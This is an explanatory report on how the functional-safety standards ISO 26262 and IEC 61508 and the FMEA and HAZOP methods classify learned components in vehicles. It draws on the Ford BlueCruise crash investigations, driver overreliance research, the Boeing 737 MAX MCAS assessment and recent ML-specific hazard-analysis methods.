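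The crashes provide limited evidence about learned components. Engineers commonly train the software that recognises vehicles or tracks a driver's eyes, but the NTSB does not discuss how Ford built its software or whether a trained model made an error. It also did not test how well current sensor systems detect stationary vehicles at night and at motorway speeds. The camera in Philadelphia never registered a threat, possibly because of a weakness in a trained model, poor light, or the short time available after the car ahead swerved.

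Most of the decisive limits were ordinary numbers that engineers had chosen, such as the 65 mph threshold, the five-second timer and the 20 mph tolerance. The phone went unnoticed because of the camera's position, which better training alone would not have fixed. The crashes are therefore strong evidence that a convenience feature can contribute to deaths while working as designed, but weak evidence about how learned components fail. Still, Ford's engineers set the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles because they could not fully trust the sensor data. Engineers who cannot trust a learned component may add a similar rule, which can create a hazard of its own.

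### Why drivers stop watching

The NTSB describes overreliance on automation as using an automated system without properly monitoring it, or in situations for which it was not designed. Drivers can do this even when they understand the system, so better instructions may not prevent it. The San Antonio driver had bought his car new, had driven it for almost 12,000 miles and understood what BlueCruise could do. According to the NTSB, unfamiliarity was not a factor in its earlier investigations of partial automation either.

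Experience can make the problem worse. Drivers learn that the system copes with certain situations, such as a straight road with little traffic, and begin to do other things in them. They are usually right that nothing will happen, and each uneventful trip reinforces the habit, but the system will eventually encounter a situation it cannot handle.

Even a driver who glances up regularly may not notice a rare hazard. In an experiment cited by the NTSB, Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) showed people very short clips of driving scenes. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, participants missed sudden, obvious ones 57% of the time. In a driving simulator, Horrey and Wickens (2007) found that people who had looked away for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of two seconds to respond to a hazard, and crashed more often. Those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5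 seconds and did not crash. Both settings were artificial, and the simulator study involved manual driving, but the results suggest that the San Antonio driver's last glance, which lasted 0.2 seconds, was practically useless.

Drivers had behaved like this for years before these crashes. In 2016, a Tesla driver died in Williston, Florida, in the first fatal partial automation crash that the NTSB investigated. Tesla's system had been on for 37 minutes of the trip and had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. In a study by Mueller and colleagues (2025), people driving with a system that required them to hold the wheel received a warning for letting go every 3.2 miles on average.

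Owners' beliefs also vary by brand. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed owners of cars from three manufacturers and found that the share comfortable treating their system as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, although none of the systems was fully self-driving. Owners in all three groups thought it was safer to do other things while the system was on than while driving manually.

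Improving the automation can make drivers less attentive. Reagan and colleagues (2025), also cited by the NTSB, found that drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving when using a later system that could steer for longer without interruption than with an earlier one from the same manufacturer. This is a problem for anyone who classifies a feature once, before it goes on sale. If the classification assumes that drivers will catch the system's mistakes, an update that reduces those mistakes may also make drivers less likely to catch the ones that remain. ISO 26262's ratings formally consider drivers' ability to avoid harm, so the assumption matters well beyond BlueCruise.

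One remedy is to have the automation keep the car less precisely in the middle of its lane. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) found that drivers stay more engaged when they share the steering with such a system. The small deviations remind them that the system is imperfect. This only works if drivers have their hands on the wheel, and a manufacturer selling comfort has an obvious reason to keep the car centred.

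### Why "no proven benefit" does not mean "harmless"

Ford and the head of IIHS have called partial automation a convenience. The head of IIHS based this largely on the crash rates in Cicchino's *Convenience or safety system?* (2024), which covers Nissan Rogues from model years 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017.

Per mile driven on motorways, Rogues with partial automation had 26% fewer rear-end crashes than Rogues with only automatic emergency braking. On roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where the automation was very unlikely to have caused the difference, they had 43% fewer. Crashes in which the car left its lane were 25% less frequent on motorways and 31% less frequent on the slower roads.

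Cicchino found no significant reduction in lane departure crashes among the BMWs. She did not compare their rear-end crashes because the BMWs with partial automation also had a more advanced system for preventing frontal collisions, and she could not have separated the effects of the two systems.

Insurance data show a similar result. The Highway Loss Data Institute, which is affiliated with IIHS, found that neither brand's partial automation produced a significant reduction in claims beyond that from the other features. But its records do not show what type of road a claim came from. IIHS acknowledges that the many claims for minor low-speed collisions could hide a benefit on fast roads.

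These studies are somewhat dated, since all the cars in them are older than BlueCruise, which Ford introduced in 2021. When the NTSB discussed crash rates in March 2026, it still relied on Cicchino's study, and the 2025 studies it cited on partial automation were about how drivers behave. Ford says drivers have used BlueCruise for more than 500 million miles. That figure can't show whether BlueCruise reduces crashes without a crash rate for comparable drivers on comparable roads, and the NTSB believes crashes involving such systems are underreported.

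Research of this kind could miss a serious hazard even if crashes prevented did not offset crashes caused. IIHS notes that most drivers switch partial automation on only occasionally, so the crash rate of a car that has it mostly reflects driving without it. If drivers used it for a tenth of their motorway miles and it doubled their risk of crashing during those miles, their overall crash rate on motorways would rise by only 10%. A difference in headlights could easily hide this increase, since acceptable headlights reduce single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15% compared with poor ones. Infrequent use could also hide a benefit, so the finding of no clear effect is compatible with a feature that helps, does nothing, or kills people in unusual circumstances.

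Ford and the NTSB both accept that partial automation is a convenience. Ford uses this as part of its defence of the product, while the NTSB argues that these systems need continued safety assessment because they may not make driving safer and are known to make drivers less attentive.

The second argument is better. People accept some risk from airbags because airbags save many lives, but a convenience may save no lives to offset the harm it does. If a heated seat burned its occupants, the fact that it was never meant to protect them would not excuse the manufacturer.

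### How regulators responded

The NTSB recommended, but cannot require, that Ford make BlueCruise work only when emergency braking is on, tighten the speed tolerances and improve the driver monitoring. In effect, this would tie the convenience feature to the safety functions that compensate for its weaknesses.

NHTSA, which can order recalls, opened an investigation into BlueCruise in April 2024. In January 2025 it upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage, covering about 129,000 Mach-Es. By then NHTSA had identified four frontal collisions involving these cars, including the two fatal ones, and two similar crashes involving other Ford models with a hands-on system. It had also collected 2,004 reports of incidents without a crash from a much larger group of Ford vehicles. It noticed a trend in these reports of drivers complaining that the cruise control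 had unexpectedly failed to slow down for a stopped or slow vehicle. These complaints are unverified and can't show how often this happens, but they suggest that many drivers didn't know the car's limits.

In June 2025, NHTSA asked Ford in *Information Request ID EA25001-01* for the engineering justification for any speed thresholds that restrict braking. It also asked what misuse Ford had considered during development, what the system does in construction zones, and how well customers' expectations match its real abilities. The agency defined the alleged defect as a failure to avoid or mitigate a crash with something in front of the car. This definition can cover a car that works exactly as designed, so Ford cannot answer the allegation just by showing that every part worked. In March 2026, Shepardson reported that the investigation was continuing.

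An investigation into Tesla's Actually Smart Summon ended differently. The feature lets owners use a phone to make their car drive to them, for example across a car park. In January 2025, NHTSA began investigating about 2.6 million Teslas after reports that cars using the feature had hit posts and parked vehicles. It closed the case in April 2026. Press reports put the number of incidents at either about 100 or 159, but nobody had been injured, and Tesla had issued six software updates.

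Smart Summon and BlueCruise can both fail to respond to a stationary object, and both rely on a person to step in. The main difference is speed. Hitting a post at low speed in a car park usually means only a repair, while hitting a stopped car at 72 mph can kill people. Smart Summon could still hurt someone, despite the reassuring lack of injuries, because a car that fails to detect a post might also fail to detect a small child.

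## How do severity ratings decide which functions count?

Carmakers use hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), the rating procedure in ISO 26262, to decide which functions need strict engineering. Engineers suppose that a function has gone wrong in a particular driving situation, then rate how badly people could be hurt, how common the situation is and how easily somebody could prevent the harm. Together, the three ratings give one of the four ASILs or QM.

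In a HARA, a feature's grade depends on the consequences of its failures, not directly on its purpose. *Hazard and Safety Analysis of Automated Transit Bus Applications* (Becker, Nasser and Brewer, 2020) applied the method to driver assistance systems for a generic 40-foot city bus. Adaptive cruise control got grades from ASIL A to ASIL C depending on the hazard, though it is easy to think of as a comfort feature. A system for detecting objects and avoiding collisions got only QM despite its protective purpose, probably because it can do little by itself. The researchers counted one kind of command it could issue, compared with 11 for the cruise control.

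### From a function to a grade

In HARA, engineers first define the "item", the system they will analyse. They write down what it does, where its boundary lies and how it interacts with other systems. For example, Lindland (2025), in *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, defines an automatic braking system and records that its commands cancel those of the adaptive cruise control.

Engineers then use guide words to list ways the item could malfunction. Lindland uses seven, for a function that is missing, excessive, incomplete, erratic, uneven, too late or too early. *Functional Safety Analysis for Infrastructure-Enabled Depot Autonomy System* (2026), which deals with automated vehicles in a depot, uses four: loss of function, more than intended, less than intended and intermittent.

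Few malfunctions are dangerous in every situation, so engineers assess each one in specific driving situations. The depot analysis uses four situations, which combine two speed ranges with two levels of pedestrian access. Becker and colleagues drew on 13 categories, including road type, weather and whether passengers were standing. They sometimes graded the same malfunction differently in different systems. Unwanted acceleration was ASIL C for the bus's cruise control, because the bus could hit a pedestrian at more than 30 mph. It was only ASIL A for automated parking, where the bus moves slowly and the driver has more time to react.

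For each pair, engineers choose a rating from each of three scales:

| Rating | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Very low probability | Simply controllable |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Low probability | Normally controllable |
| 3 | Survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Medium probability | Difficult to control or uncontrollable |
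| 4 | – | High probability | – |

Despite its name, a high controllability rating means the harm is hard to avoid. Exposure describes how often the vehicle is in the situation, not how often the malfunction occurs.

The standard uses a matrix to convert ratings into grades, but adding the ratings gives the same result as long as none is zero. A sum of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is ASIL C, 8 is ASIL B, 7 is ASIL A, and anything lower is QM. A zero on any scale rules out an ASIL. Of the 36 combinations of non-zero ratings, half are QM and only one is ASIL D.

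The worst situation sets the hazard's grade. Engineers then write a safety goal for preventing the hazard, and Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) explain in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that every requirement derived from the goal inherits that grade. Meeting these requirements can be expensive. In the edition they analysed, the standard highly recommends that software at ASIL C keep working in a reduced form after an error. At ASIL D it also highly recommends independent redundancy, with separate channels running in parallel.

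### Grading the speed chooser

The speed chooser's grade depends first on how the manufacturer defines its function. If the definition is "set the speed this driver would choose", driving fast through roadworks counts as correct behaviour because drivers usually did it, and no guide word will expose the problem. If the definition is "set a speed that suits the driver and the road", the guide word "excessive" reveals the hazard of a car going too fast for its surroundings.

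With the second definition, engineers would rate severity S3, because a car that enters roadworks at motorway speed can kill a worker or the people in a stopped vehicle. Exposure is E4 if they describe the situation as ordinary driving on a fast road. The grade then depends entirely on what they assume about the driver:

| Assumption about drivers | Controllability | Sum | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
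| Drivers in general can be relied on to cope | C0 | – | QM |
| More than 99% would slow down in time | C1 | 8 | ASIL B |
| 90–99% would slow down in time | C2 | 9 | ASIL C |
| Fewer than 90% would slow down in time | C3 | 10 | ASIL D |

So the same component, with the same training data and the same flaw, can get any grade except ASIL A.

An engineer could argue that the rating should be C0 because the driver can brake at any moment, roadworks have warning signs, and the car only fails to slow down rather than doing anything sudden. Another could reply that it should be C3 because many drivers will have stopped checking the speed and won't notice it is too high until the lane narrows.

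C0 is difficult to defend given how drivers behave with partial automation. But C3 may be too pessimistic, because a driver using the speed chooser still has to steer and therefore look at the road. C1 or C2 seems more plausible, which would make the speed chooser ASIL B or C. Becker and colleagues report that the engineering society SAE suggests the same range for excessive propulsion in light vehicles. But that guidance covers the car's basic propulsion system, and a driver can probably override an unsuitable cruising speed more easily than a faulty engine. Most carmakers keep their grades private for competitive and legal reasons, so it is hard to check what they do in practice.

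The exposure rating also depends on how engineers describe the situation. If they describe it as "roadworks", they might rate it E3, which lowers each ASIL in the table by one step. If they describe it as "roadworks at night with a stopped vehicle ahead", they might choose E2, and the speed chooser would be QM even at C1. Becker and colleagues warn against describing situations so narrowly that the grade is lowered inappropriately.

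National averages can mislead too. Most vehicles seldom cross a railway line, but a bus with a level crossing on its route crosses one many times a day. A commuter whose usual road is under repair would use the speed chooser in roadworks twice a day for months.

### Predicting what drivers will do

When engineers rate controllability, they assume a driver who is fit to drive and appropriately trained. The drunk driver in the Philadelphia BlueCruise crash would not meet this assumption. But as Salay and colleagues point out, ISO 26262 also requires engineers to mitigate reasonably foreseeable misuse, so they cannot ignore drivers who stop paying attention.

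The percentages are difficult to test. To be 95% confident that more than 99% of drivers would cope, a manufacturer would need about 300 randomly chosen drivers to face the hazard without any failures. About 30 would be enough for the 90% threshold. For the speed chooser, these drivers would also need several months' experience with it, since new users are likely to be more watchful.

Engineers therefore rely heavily on judgement. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 3,000 cases from industrial HARA projects, all involving a vehicle that produces unintended drive force. In one, a car is travelling at 40 km/h as it slows for a junction, and a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user is crossing 33 metres ahead. The experts chose S3, E4 and C1, which gives ASIL B. A language model gave the same severity and exposure ratings but rated controllability C3, which gives ASIL D.

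Wu and colleagues treat C3 as a mistake because the driver has room to react. At a steady 40 km/h, the car would take about three seconds to cover 33 metres, which should be enough time for an alert driver but perhaps not for one looking at a screen. The experts' rating is reasonable for the driver they had in mind, but would be less reasonable for a feature that encourages people to look away.

Two engineers trained in the same rules independently reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the annotations. This suggests that engineers can be consistent, at least after such training. It doesn't show that they can predict how real drivers will behave, because two engineers can share the same wrong assumption.

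Language models were much less reliable. Wu and colleagues tested nine, including GPT-5.5, on a measure that weights each grade equally and has a maximum score of 1. The best model scored 0.261 for the final grade. Controllability was the hardest of the three ratings, with a best score of 0.216. A crude rule based only on the distance to the other road user and whether anyone was in the driver's seat beat 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt.

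Asking the models to write out their reasoning first raised the share of ASIL A, B and C cases that they wrongly rated QM from 14.9% to 41.0%. Newer models may do better, but a manufacturer that lets a model draft its HARA should pay particular attention to the hazards the model rates QM.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft manufacturers use a different scale but make similar assumptions about people. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing classified the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the 737 MAX. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up in some conditions. When a sensor showed the aircraft was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, part of the tail, to bring the nose down.

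Boeing foresaw that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't, and classified this hazard as "major", which is less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determined which safety requirements the supporting systems had to meet. Boeing chose it because it believed pilots would readily notice the stabiliser's movement and counter it with the ordinary controls. If the movement continued, Boeing expected them to recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for it, which includes cutting off the electric trim that moves the stabiliser.

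Boeing had pilots assess the hazard in a simulator that reproduced only the stabiliser's movement, not the fault that might cause it. In both of the accidents that followed, the sensor on the captain's side gave a false reading. This activated MCAS and also set off several distracting warnings that the simulator tests had not included. The captain's control column shook, as it does to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the crew's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

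In October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. The automatic system pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew repeatedly countered it but did not fully counter the last few movements. In March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Ejere, killing 157. Its crew apparently cut off the electric trim, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down. Judging from the flight data, they later turned the electric trim back on, and the system pushed the nose down again.

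Boeing's expectation had some basis. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew faced the same fault, cut off the electric trim and landed safely. But that captain switched the trim back on once, and the problem returned before he cut it off for the rest of the flight. The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on all three flights differed from those Boeing had assumed.

Boeing's assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. The guidance let manufacturers assume that pilots would act immediately but gave no clear direction about multiple alerts. In 2002, a study by the FAA and industry had warned that no methods existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB recommended that the FAA develop methods for validating assumptions about pilots and make those methods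 part of certification.

The NTSB worked from preliminary accident reports and did not claim that a higher classification would have prevented the crashes. MCAS was conventional software, so it provides no evidence about how learned components fail. It does show that engineers can list the right malfunction and still misjudge its severity if they imagine, or simulate, a simpler emergency than the one people will face.

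### Ratings for machinery and industrial plants

For machinery, engineers can use the risk graph in ISO 13849. They choose whether the injury would be slight or serious, whether people are exposed to the hazard seldom or frequently, and whether avoiding the harm is possible or scarcely possible. These choices determine the required performance level, from a (the lowest) to e (the highest).

On the machine with the rotating blade, if the injury is serious and exposure is frequent, the brake needs level d when the operator can avoid the harm and level e when the operator can't. The assumption about the operator changes the required level by only one step, and a hazard that could cause serious injury always requires at least level c. But engineers use the graph to set the level for a safety function, such as the brake, and may never apply it to a feature that only sets the blade's speed.

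The general standard, IEC 61508, has four safety integrity levels (SILs). For a safety function that operates continuously, SIL 1 means a dangerous failure rate between one in a million and one in 100,000 per hour. Each higher level is ten times stricter. According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, the lowest rate anyone can claim for such a system is one in a billion per hour. HSE adds that control systems outside the safety-related category may also contribute to safety, as the tank gauge at Buncefield did.

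Under IEC 61508, a manufacturer can leave an ordinary control system out of the safety-related category only if the manufacturer allows for a dangerous failure rate higher than one in 100,000 per hour, or about one failure in 11 years of continuous operation, and demonstrates that the system achieves the rate allowed for. Omron, an automation company, reproduces IEC's summary of these conditions in its help page *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To*. A manufacturer that wants to claim a lower failure rate must classify the system as safety-related and do the work that classification requires.

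The other two conditions are that the manufacturer determine all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes and keep the control system separate from and independent of every safety-related system. The first would be a serious obstacle for many learned components. A component can reach QM under HARA because nobody thought of a hazard, but under IEC 61508 the manufacturer must search thoroughly for dangerous failures before it can leave the component unlabelled. The phrase "reasonably foreseeable" still gives the manufacturer some room to stop early.

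### What works for learned components

HARA has a major advantage for learned components because engineers assume that the malfunction occurs, so they don't have to know why it would happen or how likely it is. They can grade "speed too high" without knowing that the training data include drivers who sped through roadworks.

Salay and colleagues argue that machine learning creates new kinds of faults, such as a bad training set, but no new kinds of failure, because whatever goes wrong during training results in an incorrect output for some input. This argument is most useful when the output is simple. The speed chooser produces a single number, which can be too high, too low or badly timed. A component that plans a car's path through traffic can go wrong in many more ways, which a few guide words will describe only loosely.

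The hazard must still be on the list, and ISO 26262 limits that list to hazards caused by malfunctions. Salay and colleagues recommended broadening the definition of "hazard" to include harm from complex interactions between people and the vehicle, such as drivers losing skill or attention as they rely on automation.

Such changes can also make an initially accurate rating wrong. The QM rating of the collision avoidance system on Becker and colleagues' bus may be accurate only while drivers watch for obstacles themselves.

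Exposure ratings are less reliable for learned components than for random electronic faults. Lowering the grade for a rare situation makes sense when the fault is random, because the two are unlikely to coincide. If a car spends 1% of its time in roadworks, only about one random fault in 100 will happen there. But learned components tend to make more mistakes in uncommon situations, as the National Academies explain, and the speed chooser goes wrong because the car is in roadworks. Rarity still limits how often this can happen, but engineers who lower the grade as they would for a random fault will underestimate the risk.

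Even a correct grade may lead to unsuitable requirements. ISO 26262 relies on engineers checking software against a complete specification, which a training set cannot provide. Salay and colleagues examined the standard's 34 techniques for developing individual software units and found that about 40% did not apply to learned components at all, such as a rule against using the same variable name for several purposes. If the speed chooser were ASIL D, its engineers would have to follow many recommendations, some of them irrelevant to how it might fail.

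Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard state what each technique is meant to achieve, so that developers of learned components could find an equivalent. They also suggested partial specifications, such as a rule that rejects any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall. A third suggestion was to restrict a learned component to options known to be safe. For the speed chooser, ordinary software could reject any speed above the temporary limit, provided that the limit was available to it. Salay and Czarnecki later worked through the standard's software requirements one by one in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) and proposed additions where they found gaps.

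Salay and colleagues analysed the 2011 edition of ISO 26262. The 2018 edition still deals only with hazards from malfunctions, and ISO covers functional insufficiencies separately, in ISO 21448. A QM grade therefore means only that malfunctions don't call for ISO 26262's special measures, not that the function is good enough for the road.

Driverless vehicles have no driver whose reactions engineers could rate. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose instead rating how reliably the vehicle can switch to a fallback in time and how well other road users can anticipate its movements. A manufacturer would have to say how many times it tested the fallback and under what conditions, because a vehicle that plans to pull onto the hard shoulder cannot do so if the shoulder is blocked. Carmakers could usefully provide the same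 evidence when they claim that human drivers will cope with a failure.

IEC 61508 is also being revised, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition. The draft described by BSI, the British standards body, divides AI software into classes. It covers the first class directly and the second only in combination with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. According to Genorma's catalogue entry *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, the new material in the standard's first part on AI, human factors and security is limited to hazard and risk analysis and references to outside guidance. Engineers will therefore still need another way to find out how a learned component could fail.

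## Can part-by-part methods list the ways a learned component fails?

Engineers often look for possible failures by going through a product one piece at a time. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they list the ways each part can go wrong and work out what would happen next. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), they apply guide words, such as "more" and "late", to each function. With either method, they can usually list the wrong outputs a learned component could produce, but they struggle to say what would cause those outputs, how often they would occur or whether anybody would notice.

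### How FMEA works

Engineers fill in an FMEA table from the bottom up. They divide the design into blocks and list the ways each block can fail, called failure modes, such as a valve sticking open. For each failure mode, they record the possible causes and the effects on the rest of the product. They build a fault tree from the top down, starting with an accident and tracing it back to the events that could combine to cause it.

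*A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) describes the last task as rating each failure mode for severity, occurrence and chance of detection. The scales usually run from 1 to 10, and a high detection rating means the failure is hard to catch. Engineers multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000, and work first on the failure modes with the highest numbers.

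These numbers help a team decide what to fix, but they are a poor guide to which parts are safety-relevant. One reason, according to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), is that annoyances, lost functions and safety failures are all rated on the same severity scale. An analyst who rates a failure as an annoyance has already decided that it isn't safety-relevant, as GM's engineers did with stalls. Rating a stall 3 instead of 9 for severity would cut its risk priority number by two-thirds. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) adds that severity ratings rely largely on experts' subjective judgement.

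The detection rating causes a different problem. Suppose a failure has a severity of 10 and an occurrence rating of 3. If no test could catch it, its detection rating is 10 and its risk priority number is 300. A good test that lowers the detection rating to 2 cuts the number to 60, although the failure is just as deadly when the test misses it. A manufacturer that treated only parts scoring above 100 as safety-relevant would drop this part from the list because it is well tested. Severity therefore has to count on its own when deciding what is safety-relevant.

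### The speed chooser's FMEA

Here are three rows for the speed chooser, with illustrative ratings:

| Failure mode | Effect | Cause | Severity | Occurrence | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sends no speed | Cruise control switches off and alerts the driver | Loose connector, crashed processor | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Sends an impossible speed, such as 900 km/h | Cruise control rejects it and keeps the old speed | Corrupted message | 3 | 2 | 1 |
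| Sets the wrong speed, too high for the road | Car enters roadworks at motorway speed and hits a worker | Training data from drivers who sped through roadworks; other causes unknown | 10 | ? | ? |

The first two rows are routine. Engineers know from experience how often connectors come loose, and the cruise control can easily detect a missing or absurd message. An engineer could write down the third row's failure mode just as easily, without knowing anything about machine learning, but its risk priority number could be anything from 10 to 1,000.

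The table gives one cause for the wrong speed only because the example was invented with that flaw. An engineer looking at the real component would have to guess whether it had learned from mislabelled speeds, linked high speeds to some irrelevant feature of the road, or failed for another reason. Dividing the component into smaller parts may not help either. Zeller's Siemens presentation, *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, lists the difficulty of breaking such systems into understandable blocks as one reason their safety is hard to assure. In a conventional speed controller, an engineer can examine the code that reads the speed limit, but a neural network that chooses the speed may have no separate part that deals with roadworks.

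It isn't clear what the occurrence rating should count, because the speed chooser may be wrong on a tiny share of all journeys but almost every time it meets roadworks. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) shows one way to estimate how often a learned sign detector fails in an emergency braking system. It takes the proportion of random images that the detector gets wrong and enters this in a fault tree as a constant probability of failure. The paper acknowledges that this treats the detector's mistakes like random hardware failures, and that in the worst case they are systematic.

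The difference is large when a system gets several chances. If a detector misses one image in 100 at random, it will miss two in a row about once in 10,000 times. But if it misses a sign because a branch partly covers it, the next image will probably show the same branch, so the chance of missing both stays close to one in 100.

Detecting the speed chooser's mistake is harder still, because the result looks like an ordinary speed. A check for impossible values would miss it. Comparing the chosen speeds with drivers' speeds would miss it too, because drivers made the same choice.

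The effects column depends on which situations engineers consider. *Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) points out that for a driverless vehicle, it is difficult to find a complete or even representative set of scenes in which to examine a failure's effects. An incomplete set is a serious problem if the team finds no deadly scene and concludes that none exists. It matters less for the speed chooser's severity rating, because one deadly scene is enough to justify a 10.

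FMEA works better on the hardware around a learned component. *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) used it to study the cameras in self-driving cars. A camera is a physical part that can fail in ways such as having a dirty lens, and engineers can put dirt on a lens and watch what the driving software does.

### Adding guide words

HAZOP came from the chemical industry about 50 years ago. Qi, Conmy and colleagues explain in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* that a team of specialists divides a system into "nodes", each with its own function, and combines guide words with the attributes of each node. In a chemical plant, "no" and "flow" might describe a blocked pipe. The team then asks whether that departure from the design could be dangerous, what might cause it and how to prevent it.

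For the speed chooser, the guide word "more" gives the excessive speed already in the FMEA table. "Less" gives a car driving so slowly on a motorway that a lorry might hit it from behind. "Late" gives a car that slows down only after it has passed the first workers. An attentive engineer could have added the last two failures to the FMEA, but the guide words make them harder to forget.

However, the guide words don't show why the component would set these speeds. As in HARA, engineers will also identify the speeding only if they have defined the function as more than matching the driver's habits.

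### Looking for causes in the training process

Engineers can't easily take a trained model apart, but they can examine how it was made. Torc, a company that develops self-driving trucks, published a method for this in 2025. In *Introducing The ML FMEA*, Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues adapted process FMEA, which manufacturers use to find weaknesses in a production process. They treat a model as the product of its training process and expect a good process to produce a good model.

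They divide the process into 11 steps, from requesting data to analysing feedback on the model in use. For each step, they list possible failures and remedies in a template that anyone can download. For example, data may arrive so late that the model trains on the wrong season. During analysis, a team may rely too heavily on a single measure of performance. After release, a model that continues to learn may learn something that nobody has tested, so they recommend switching this learning off. Doing so would defeat much of the purpose of a speed chooser that kept adapting to its owner.

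The method can make a vague diagnosis more precise. At Torc's *The ML FMEA Virtual Event* (2025), the safety engineer Krzysztof Pennar said that analysts might respond to a model's mistakes by recommending better training data, when the data are fine but the people labelling them have made systematic errors. Going through the steps could expose the labelling errors. Some of the template's remedies are less convincing. If engineers have prepared the input data in a way that makes it hard for the model to learn, the suggested remedy is to document what they did, which would make the mistake easier to trace but wouldn't correct it.

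The template might not catch the speed chooser's flaw. Its remedy for incomplete data is to collect a diverse and representative sample, but a representative sample would still contain many drivers speeding through roadworks. Collecting more of this data could reinforce the speed chooser's habit. The template's advice to define the problem clearly before requesting data is more useful. A careful team might then ask whether it wants the speed that drivers choose or a safe speed, but it would have to think of that question itself.

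Torc's method also can't determine whether a component is safety-relevant, because it needs that answer as an input. Schmitt said at the event that the severity ratings come from the analysis of the whole system. Another speaker said that using the method without a separate hazard and risk analysis would be "problematic". The team did not present the method as a solution to unknown failures.

Schmitt and colleagues had not tested the method against real incidents when they introduced it, and they had yet to produce a proof of concept. In *The ML FMEA in Action*, Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues (2026) report applying a revised version to autonomous vehicles and humanoid robots. They added a "Step Zero", in which engineers analyse the hazards of the whole system before they start on the model. They also wrote new criteria for severity, occurrence and detection because the usual ones had proved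 ambiguous.

Another new step covers how a team constructs the answers or rewards a model learns from. The speed chooser went wrong at this step because its developers treated drivers' past speeds as correct answers. Schmitt and colleagues now call the method proven. Their applications are evidence that engineers can use it on real products, but showing that it prevents accidents would require comparing its results with failures in the field.

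*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) extends FMEA beyond data and models to tools, organisations and groups of AI agents. Its categories include changes to the software a model depends on, people's tendency to trust automation too much, and the "emergent collective behavior" of several agents. These categories help engineers decide where to look. But an engineer who writes "emergent behaviour" in a table still doesn't know what the behaviour will be, and so can't trace its effects or rate its severity.

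### Starting from the wrong answers

Engineers can avoid some of the difficulty with causes by focusing on outputs. In 2019, Salay and colleagues published a version of FMEA for classifiers, components that choose from a fixed list of labels. *Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2021), a survey, reports that the method can identify failure modes and risk levels in the models that self-driving cars use to perceive their surroundings.

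If a classifier chooses from a fixed list of labels, we can count its possible wrong answers. With ten labels, it can mistake one for another in 90 ways. Some of these errors matter far more than others. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist may make little difference to how the car behaves, but missing the pedestrian by labelling them as part of the road could be fatal. Salay and colleagues demonstrated the method on an automated driving case study, not on real accidents.

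A complete list of confusions still leaves out how long they last. A car may cope if it misses a pedestrian in one image but not if it misses the same pedestrian for two seconds. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) addresses this by starting with dangerous behaviour by the vehicle and working back to the patterns of error in a module that could produce it. Its example is an automated speed control, similar to the speed chooser. A speed that is 20 km/h too high for half a second is unlikely to hurt anyone, but the same error throughout a stretch of roadworks could. Engineers can use this approach to identify which errors to worry about, but they still have to recognise the dangerous behaviour first.

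### Three levels of HAZOP for an underwater vehicle

Qi and colleagues combined the analysis of outputs with the search for causes. Their method, HILLS, is a HAZOP at three levels: the whole system, the process of developing the model, and the inside of the model. They published it in 2022 with a case study of an underwater vehicle that finds a dock and steers itself in. A learned model detects and locates objects in the vehicle's camera images, and the vehicle uses the results to plan its path.

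They applied the guide word "no" to the whole system and considered a vehicle that takes no action while the current pushes it off course. They recorded the hazard as an "erratic trajectory", which could take the vehicle into an unsafe area. One possible cause was a camera that had stopped sending data, and one remedy was a backup guidance system that uses sound.

The analysis of the development process used old guide words with new meanings and added new ones, such as "wrong", "incomplete" and "perturbed", which describes data that an attacker has altered. Applying "wrong" to labels pointed to people mislabelling images, which could make the model less accurate. The analysis of the model itself grouped layers by function, such as extracting features from an image. If the model extracted features imprecisely, a possible cause was too few layers, and the remedy was to use more.

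The case study shows that guide words can produce plausible causes at every level, but the entries become less specific about harm as the analysis goes deeper. A system-level row ends with the vehicle in an unsafe area, whereas a row about the inside of the model often ends with "wrong outputs", which could mean a harmless error or a collision. Qi and colleagues call problems in the two lower levels "latent hazards" because they can't directly cause an accident.

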